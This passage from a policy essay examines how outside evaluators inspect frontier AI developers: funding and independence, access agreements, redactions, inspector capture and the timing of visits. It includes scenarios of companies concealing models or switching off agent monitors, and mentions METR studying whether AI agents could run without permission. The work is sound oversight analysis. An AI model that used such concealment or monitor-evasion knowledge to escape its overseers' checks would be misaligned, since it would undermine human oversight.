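Random assignment is harder for AI inspections because there are so few inspectors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has twelve members with different specialties, so an inspection of biological risks might have only two or three suitable candidates. A random draw among three would still prevent the company from choosing the most lenient inspector, provided that someone else wrote the shortlist and the company had to give a reason, such as a security concern, to reject a candidate.

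The companies may shrink the shortlist further. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks that include a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, but an organisation limited to one developer may depend on it for most of its work. A ban on moving individual staff between rivals would protect secrets and do less harm to independence than a ban on the whole organisation.

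Payment from a common pool should be easier to adopt, because it works even with few inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company contribute around 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company on 2025 figures. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. With only a few contributors, one company's threat to leave could still influence the fund, so contributions would probably need to be compulsory or fixed years in advance. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum proposal about benchmark scores, suggests a looser arrangement in which companies, governments and donors all fund nonprofit auditors, no single funder is indispensable, and companies hold no board seats.

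How well back-checks would work at AI developers depends on the evidence being checked. A second team can reread the same logs and, if the company keeps a copy of the exact model tested, rerun the test. A large difference in the results would need explaining. Interviews are harder to repeat, because the first one gives the employee practice and managers time to discuss the answers. The Gujarat colleges also had standard procedures for measuring each pollutant, whereas evaluators have no agreed way to judge whether a company's safety culture is sound or its account of an incident is complete.

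Pay for accuracy is the hardest remedy to transfer to AI inspections because there is no reliable measurement to check findings against. A bonus might instead reward inspectors for agreeing with the second team, and a bonus for each problem found would encourage false alarms. Pay for accuracy might work for narrow tasks with a checkable answer, such as finding faults planted in a test system. For the rest of an inspection, flat pay that covers the full cost of the work seems safer.

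Cooling-off periods and limits on shareholdings are simple to write, but they can rule out qualified people in a field that has few. Koivula and Tlaie note that some of the people with the right skills come from AI companies, may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. A long ban on inspecting former employers would exclude some of the people who understand those companies best. A shorter ban, combined with a rule against inspecting a company while holding its shares, would remove the clearest conflicts and keep more expertise.

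### Accenture's role at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

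Accenture already had a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reported that the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025. Anthropic described a joint product to help corporate technology chiefs adopt Claude Code, its programming tool. If Faculty found something alarming about Claude, Accenture could lose consulting business as well as the evaluation contract. This makes V in the inequality much larger than the evaluation fee. Nothing public suggests that Faculty has held anything back, and the arrangement is too new to judge by results.

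Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent and no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports. The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will bring in other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models.

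These are fair reasons to begin before a pool exists, but they are weaker reasons for choosing a business partner as the first evaluator. Money also doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to a pool. Anthropic's planned investment comes to at least $200 million a year, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected a company to contribute.

### The evaluators' letter and METR's refusal of payment

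On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It asks AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the letter says, a company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture's existing work with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which could serve as a rough back-check.

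METR goes beyond the letter's request by refusing all payment for its evaluations. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). METR therefore doesn't need fees from the companies, but it still needs them to grant it access. A developer unhappy with one report could give METR less access next time, so refusing payment reduces V, but not to zero.

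Donors may have interests too. AFP reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its connections with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to many of the forum's members. He says they share donors from the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, and exchange staff and board members with each other and with the industry. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

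Such ties aren't evidence that anyone has softened a report, and a donor worried about catastrophic risk might prefer a harsh one. But two evaluators with the same donors and overlapping boards are less independent of each other than they appear, which weakens any plan to use one as a back-check on the other. The forum's members could also benefit from the letter, since its condition on other business would exclude large consulting firms that might compete with them.

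OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in November 2026. In many cases it also approves individual team members, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices but compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The prospect of being bought could influence an assessor far more than a fee would, even if no sale happens.

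### Too few inspectors

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports, while the leading developers employ thousands. Apollo's team at OpenAI and METR's team at Anthropic are each to have six people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected to the Anthropic plan because "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents, so some things will go unreviewed. Krell was commenting from outside, but his concern is consistent with the experience of the two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly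 worse than human researchers'.

A small inspection team makes it easier for a company to conceal problems, even if every inspector is independent. Staff may not need to hide a document if no inspector has time to read it. A small team also has to choose what to examine, and if it lets the company suggest where to look, the company regains some of the influence it gave up by not paying the inspectors. The team can reduce this risk by drawing part of its sample at random and choosing the rest based on its own assessment of where staff have a motive to conceal problems.

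The shortage also makes it hard to reject Accenture outright. A firm that size can probably supply more people than the nonprofits can, at least for work that doesn't need rare expertise. Anthropic could use Accenture for checks that another team can repeat, and use evaluators with fewer commercial ties for judgements that are harder to verify. It has not announced such a division, though its plan to use several evaluators would allow one.

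### Who requires or encourages outside audits

Most official measures adopted or proposed in 2026 leave the company a large say in who inspects it. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, according to NPR, although President Trump has called it "morally binding".

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A developer would ordinarily choose and pay the auditor, as the Gujarat plants did.

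California's approach uses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed a market in which the government would license these organisations. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills, though OpenAI said it would prefer federal requirements.

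The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would also use IVOs. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill partly because it would create a market for independent verification and so attract engineers and auditors to the field. That would ease the shortage, but the market could also reproduce the incentives that failed in Gujarat if developers were free to choose the most lenient organisation on the list.

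| Measure | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | Unsettled; either the company or the evaluator's own funders could |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits required from 2028 | The developer, which commissions the audit | Presumably the developer |
| California SB 813 | Law | Probably the developer, from approved organisations | Probably the developer |
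| California AB 1405 | Law | A registry does not by itself assign auditors | A registry does not by itself change who pays |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Probably the developer, from approved organisations | Probably the developer |

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, gives a similar warning about the market his organisation helped to design. He told CNBC that, without government oversight, evaluators could come to rely on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes licensing, since an organisation that could lose its licence has more to fear from a false report. But Gujarat's regulator could already withdraw an auditor's certification, and more than a quarter of the readings by auditors on ordinary terms were still false passes. A licensing body would need its own way to detect bad audits, most obviously back-checks.

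## Agreeing what inspectors may see and publish

Inspectors with no financial ties to a company still need its permission to enter. They normally get it by signing an access agreement, which sets out what they may examine, whom they may question and what they may publish. These terms can keep facts from the inspectors or the public without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

Suppose Tarnbrook, the fictional developer, offers its inspectors access to "all models released or scheduled for release". The large model it trained in the spring is neither, so nobody has to mention it. Another clause excludes supplier contracts as commercially sensitive, which removes the invoices for the extra computing power. A third lets Tarnbrook choose which employees the inspectors interview. The inspectors could leave without learning about the model even if staff answered every question truthfully. Only the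 few people who drafted the agreement would need to know why its terms are so narrow, and everyone else could enforce them in good faith.

### Access to systems, documents and staff

An agreement can define the systems it covers by name or by description. A list of names covers only the systems the company has chosen to declare. A description such as "every model trained since January with more than a stated amount of computing power" also covers undeclared models, so failing to declare one would breach the agreement.

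METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, could start running without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed each company rather than a particular product, and was not tied to a public release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it reasons.

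OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are narrower. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a problem in the second-largest run would be out of scope. Earlier testing was also divided by topic. According to OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), METR tested autonomy, Pattern Labs cybersecurity and Apollo deception. Dividing the work this way is efficient, but it may leave nobody responsible for problems that fall between topics.

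Exclusions remove material from an inspection even when it concerns a system within scope. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR would have access similar to an employee's, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Each exclusion has an obvious justification but could also cover something an inspector needs. For example, if lawyers lead the investigation of every incident, many of the resulting documents may be privileged. In American law, privilege generally protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so an agreement can require the company to supply those facts from logs or in a new statement. Architecture matters to inspectors because some designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, making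 it harder to monitor.

General grounds for refusal are harder to police than a short list of exclusions. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. An unfavourable document could easily contain intellectual property too, and Apollo can't judge whether a refusal is justified without seeing the document. Courts handle a similar problem with a privilege log, in which a party lists the date and author of each document it is withholding and the reason, but not the contents. An access agreement could require the same kind of list. A company could still leave a document off the list, but that would be a breach of contract.

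Interview clauses determine whether inspectors can hear from people the company would not have chosen. Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. But asking reveals whom the assessors are interested in and may give the company a good idea why.

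Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in the same story that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with staff because they reveal what outsiders have missed. Internal messages can do the same without requiring anyone to come forward. An inspector who searches them for complaints about a failed test may find a discussion that managers would not have thought, or wanted, to hand over.

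The agreement also limits how long inspectors have. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack at first had two days on site, then were invited back twice, for a total of six days. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the analysis they had left to AI agents often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

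### Control over the report

Some agreements let the company approve the whole report. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR's conclusions were fairly reassuring, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have kept to the understanding if the report had been damaging.

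The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the public version, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments. It told readers about a redaction only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that the redactions removed some interesting supporting details without any note.

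Each company could also withdraw from the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose six companies join such a study and two leave when they see that their results are bad. The published report would describe four fairly well-run companies, and readers would not know that there had been others. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's pilot this way. An agreement could require all participants to be named publicly at the start, so that readers would know if any had left.

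If the company can redact what inspectors publish, readers need to know whether it did. Separately from the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher in July and August to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose any redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything, or how important it was.

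### The 2026 agreements compared

Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio is in the first and METR is in the third. OpenAI has instead negotiated different terms with each of its four assessors.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could or can see | Main limits | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, February–March | Most capable internal models; non-public information on how each company used and monitored them | Silent withdrawal; redactions disclosed only if METR thought them highly relevant | METR |
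| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model; raw chain of thought; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve publication | METR |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, summer | Too much material for three people to read themselves | Six days on site in total | Mother Jones |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July–11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Escorts on site; OpenAI's own devices; only a summary published; no right to disclose redactions | CNA |
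| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, 12 August–29 October | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so | METR |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication | CNA |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | CNA |
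| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Publication rights similar to the second tier's; three kinds of information off limits | CNA |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI may request redactions; special rule on what employees say | Mowshowitz |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one large run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment not yet agreed | Mowshowitz |
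| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, approved researchers | Cannot publish results about models used only internally | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | ITPro |

Transluce's limit may matter more than its low position in the table suggests. Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally, and Transluce can examine some of them. But if it finds a serious weakness in OpenAI's tests of such a model, it cannot publish the result. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access to models and information on how test results affect release decisions.

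Mowshowitz also points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will study how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors work. An assessor could find that a monitor works well and never learn that a team had switched it off for a week to meet a deadline.

As written, Anthropic's third tier is the broadest of these arrangements. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. According to UA.News, Anthropic may ask METR to remove customer data, privileged information and architecture from a report, whereas CNA describes the same three as off limits to METR altogether. This difference matters because METR can publicly question a redaction, but can hardly question the withholding of information it has never seen.

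Anthropic had not yet tested these terms when METR published its study of research speed on 5 November. That study began earlier, under terms that gave Anthropic a much wider right to redact, covering any non-public information. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence Anthropic removed included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, or limits that might slow AI research. METR could publish its conclusion that it had found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but readers couldn't check the reasoning.

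Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR changed its view of various bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, according to its summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. If Anthropic had supplied less detail, METR might have settled on one of its earlier views and reported it in good faith.

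METR's right to disclose redactions did help. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. In its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR was able to describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Inspectors can also check what a company leaves out of its own publications. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and drew on a version containing five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public one.

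### Publishing what employees say

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI provides an attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently, according to Apollo's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz. An attestation is a formal company statement that a fact is true, for which the company can be held to account. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

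Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that staff used a new model for two weeks without monitoring. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it, and OpenAI can't later dismiss it as one employee's mistake. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are missing or out of scope, Apollo can report only that it asked for an attestation and did not get one. It is unclear how much Apollo could say about the subject of the request.

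The rule has some merit because employees can misremember or misunderstand events, and one with a grudge might invent something. A published attestation is also better evidence than an anonymous remark. But the rule gives OpenAI early warning of what its staff have been saying. If only five people knew about the unmonitored model, a request for an attestation could reveal who talked, and staff who expect this may say less. Apollo can reduce the danger by looking for the records first and asking OpenAI for an attestation only if that fails.

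A refusal tells readers little if the company often refuses for harmless reasons. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that a claim put to the company concerns a serious problem. The company refuses to attest to 80% of the serious claims, and also to 40% of the harmless ones, because they touch on trade secrets. After a refusal, the chance that the problem is serious is

0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 18%

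If the agreement allowed so few grounds for refusal that the company refused only 10% of harmless claims, the same calculation would give about 47%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why narrow grounds matter even when the company keeps the right to refuse. Narrow grounds make each refusal more informative, and so more damaging to a company with something to hide. The same reasoning applies to redactions.

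### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

AI companies compete largely on knowledge that rivals could use as soon as they read it, such as which training method worked. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That would worsen the risks METR was studying. He also said that METR formed its conclusions with complete independence and that many of them matched his own.

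Companies also have security reasons to limit what inspectors see and publish. A detailed account of a weakness in a company's monitoring could help an attacker until the company fixes it, and giving outsiders copies of internal files creates new opportunities for theft. OpenAI addressed the risk of theft during the METR and Redwood pilot with precautions such as escorts and devices that never left the premises, while still letting the researchers read the code.

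Companies also worry about evaluators who work for their rivals. METR, for example, has staff inside Anthropic and is also due to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It could assign a separate team to each company, but it has few staff.

These concerns are reasonable, and METR shares some of them. In its June evaluation, METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for sensitive intellectual property. The dispute is mainly over how much information should be protected and who should decide. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters, according to CNA, that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In the study of research speed, for example, the methods that were speeding up Anthropic's research were both its most valuable secrets and the main subject of the study.

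Sensitive evidence can be protected without withholding it from everyone. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The company could let the evaluator publish a range instead of an exact figure. Redactions could also expire after a year or so unless the company justified extending them, since training methods that are valuable today may soon be common knowledge. These measures would make readers less dependent on one evaluator's judgement, though none would give them the evidence immediately.

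Critics of OpenAI's terms object more to the company's control over the inspection than to its secrecy. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or set different terms for each of them. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Sam Altman had already promised access like an employee's. All three have a dispute with OpenAI, so their claims call for some caution, but the published terms support their main point.

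OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. That would be a good defence of a first trial, but it is a weaker defence of OpenAI's restrictions because, as far as the published terms show, Anthropic had let METR's team work without a list of approved employees a month earlier.

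### METR's proposals of October 2026

METR proposed terms for such agreements on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. Developers would allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and transparency about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. For experiments on unreleased models, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones reports.

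A company can often neutralise a bad finding by delaying its publication until after a product release or a share sale. METR avoided this with its study of research speed, which it finished on 29 October and published a week later, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Tarnbrook's inspectors are working four months before a listing, so they should get a publication deadline into the contract, along with a rule that any redaction still in dispute on that day stays in place but is marked as disputed.

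METR's proposals would work best together, because private interviews can put inspectors in touch with staff who know of a problem, and a right to publish stops the company from suppressing what those staff reveal. Disclosing an inspection's limits is the proposal a company can most easily accept, because it exposes no secrets. It gives inspectors no more evidence, but it stops readers from mistaking a narrow inspection for a thorough one.

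METR also published a proposal for assessing alignment, which is how far models behave as their developers intend. METR envisaged a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, using the Hugging Face attack as its example. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to a less expansive assessment. Because the proposal was already public, readers can see what METR wanted and did not get. Other inspectors could also publish their standard terms before they negotiate.

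### Whether long residence makes inspectors sympathetic

Inspectors with broad access may stay for months or years. They get to know the systems and hear more casual remarks, but they may also come to like the staff and see problems as the company sees them. Regulators call it capture when inspectors start to serve the interests of those they oversee.

According to UA.News, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. The two are similar in everyday access but much less so in power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and penalise the bank, whereas METR is there under a contract. METR also has more freedom to publish than bank examiners, whose findings on individual banks are generally confidential.

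The record of resident bank examiners is not very reassuring. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with supervisory staff and described excessive deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. The interviews took place after the crisis and had no comparison group of visiting examiners, so they can't show that being stationed at the banks caused the deference.

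US regulators try to limit capture by rotating inspectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, generally limits them to seven years at one site. These limits give inspectors enough time to learn a complicated operation. But if capture can begin within weeks, as Beim's interviewee suggested, a limit of five or seven years would be too long to prevent it.

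Resident inspectors can also miss a problem without being captured. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, although the NRC had inspectors at the site. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given it inaccurate and incomplete information. Because the NRC considered the operator a good performer, it had inspected less and asked fewer questions. In 2006 the operating company admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. Rotation might have brought in an inspector less inclined to trust the plant's reputation, but it would not by itself have corrected the false statements.

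The comparison with AI developers is only partial. A nuclear plant changes slowly and its inspectors follow detailed procedures, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times a year. Most evaluators' stays so far have also been much shorter than an examiner's posting. Sympathy with the company has nevertheless affected their work. METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships influenced the *Frontier Risk Report*, including its decision to allow silent withdrawal and its fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator with less integrity would not have disclosed these influences. Because METR's staff were not stationed at any of these companies,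 the pressure came from wanting to be invited back.

Rotating individual inspectors can't remove that pressure, because the whole organisation feels it. Staggered rotation could still reduce personal loyalties without losing much experience. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic every six months, each would stay for 18 months, and four would have at least six months' experience just after each change. METR could also give colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic the final say on what goes into the report. They would be less likely to leave out an unflattering claim out of personal loyalty, although they too would want METR to keep its access.

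## Deciding when to visit and how much notice to give

A company that has agreed to broad access can still protect itself by influencing the date of the visit. Tarnbrook might propose a week in late summer, when the spring training run is long over, the two people who ran it are on holiday, and the machines are busy with other work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence when assessments that use non-public information happen. The access agreement therefore needs to specify who picks the date and how far ahead the company learns of it.

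### What staff can change before inspectors arrive

Notice matters because most concealment takes time. The table gives rough judgements of what staff could do under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Notice | What staff can change | What they can't easily change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit | Weeks or months | Rehearse answers, rewrite records, suspend a risky practice, move a project or a person elsewhere | Records held by outsiders; what former employees remember |
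| Short-notice visit | Hours to a few days | Brief key staff, finish overdue paperwork, switch off a tool, edit or delete files | The habits of a whole department; a large cluster of machines; a year of records that must agree with each other |
| Unannounced visit | None, apart from the time between reception and the room | Warn colleagues, close a program, edit a log remotely | What is on desks and screens; how people were working that morning; hardware |
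| Permanent presence | None on any given day, though staff always know that inspectors are around | Learn the inspectors' routine and move sensitive conversations elsewhere | Everyday practice, unless staff keep up the pretence for months |

The notice period should depend on how quickly evidence can disappear. In hospital accreditation, short notice might mean 48 hours, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. International nuclear inspectors working under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens their access, generally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. A day is often short enough because nuclear material can leave traces that survive a clean-up. A deleted AI model leaves no such physical traces, although other records of it may survive.

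If inspectors are permanently on site, staff have no arrival date to prepare for, but they can still warn each other that an inspector is walking over. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids nuclear plant employees from announcing an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to. An AI developer could easily accept the same rule. It would achieve little if inspectors needed an escort, as the METR and Redwood researchers did at OpenAI, because whoever arranged the escort would know the inspector was coming.

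### The inspection game

Game theorists have a simple model of the choice a company faces, called the inspection game. Suppose hiding a breach is worth g to the company. Inspectors visit with probability v. If they visit, they find the breach with probability d, and the company then loses P. (In the earlier inequality about lenient inspectors, d and P described the inspector's risk. Here they describe the company's.) Hiding pays unless

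v × d × P > g

Suppose g is $10 million, P is $40 million and v is 0.5. If an unannounced visit has a 0.6 chance of finding the breach, the company's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × $40 million = $12 million. That is more than the $10 million it gains, so hiding the breach doesn't pay. If advance notice cuts the chance of detection to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × $40 million = $4 million, which is less than the gain, so hiding the breach becomes profitable.

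More visits can't make up for giving notice in this example. Even if the inspectors were certain to come, the expected loss with notice would be only 8. The penalty would have to rise above 100 to deter the company at the original rate of visits. Without notice, the inspectors could cut v to about 0.42 before hiding became worthwhile. Unannounced inspections therefore require fewer visits, which is useful in a field with so few inspectors.

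Deterrence also depends heavily on P, which may be small when inspectors lack a regulator's powers. If P were 15 in the example, hiding the breach would be worthwhile even if every visit found it, because the expected penalty would be only 0.5 × 1 × 15 = 7.5. A penalty that deters the board also might not deter an engineer, who may protect his own bonus by hiding a failed test while his employer bears nearly all of the loss.

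If three unannounced visits each had an independent 0.6 chance of finding a breach, at least one would find it about 94% of the time. The real chance is lower because the visits aren't independent. If staff have hidden something where the first team didn't look, the second team may well not look there either.

After several clean visits, inspectors may decide that their time is better spent elsewhere and come less often, which can make hiding problems worthwhile again. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant's good reputation, for example, led its regulator to inspect it less. Inspectors can guard against this by committing in advance to a minimum rate of visits, high enough to deter hiding, and choosing the dates at random.

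### When more auditing leads to more hiding

The game treats d as fixed, but a company can spend money and effort to lower it. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2016) models a factory that does this. A buyer audits the factory and stops buying from it if the audit goes badly. The factory can put effort into preventing harm to workers or the environment, and into hiding information from the auditor.

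More auditing makes both safety and hiding more valuable to a factory, but each partly substitutes for the other. A factory that is good at hiding gains less by being safe, since the auditor probably won't discover the danger. The factory's incentive to take care depends on v × d, the chance that an auditor comes and sees through the hiding. If d falls faster than v rises, the factory takes less care. In the earlier example, suppose inspectors raise v from 0.5 to 0.8 and the company responds by hiding problems better, which halves d from 0.6 to 0.3. The company's expected loss falls from 12 to 9.6, which makes hiding worthwhile again.

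Whether this happens depends on the cost of hiding. Let h be the probability that hiding works, C′(h) the cost of hiding slightly better, and C″(h) the rate at which that cost is rising. More auditing reduces care when

C′(h) > (1 − h) × C″(h)

For example, if the total cost of hiding grows with the square of h, the condition holds once hiding works more than half the time. More generally, Plambeck and Taylor show that the condition holds if the factory is likely to hide successfully. If hiding quickly becomes very expensive, the condition may fail, in which case more auditing makes the factory safer.

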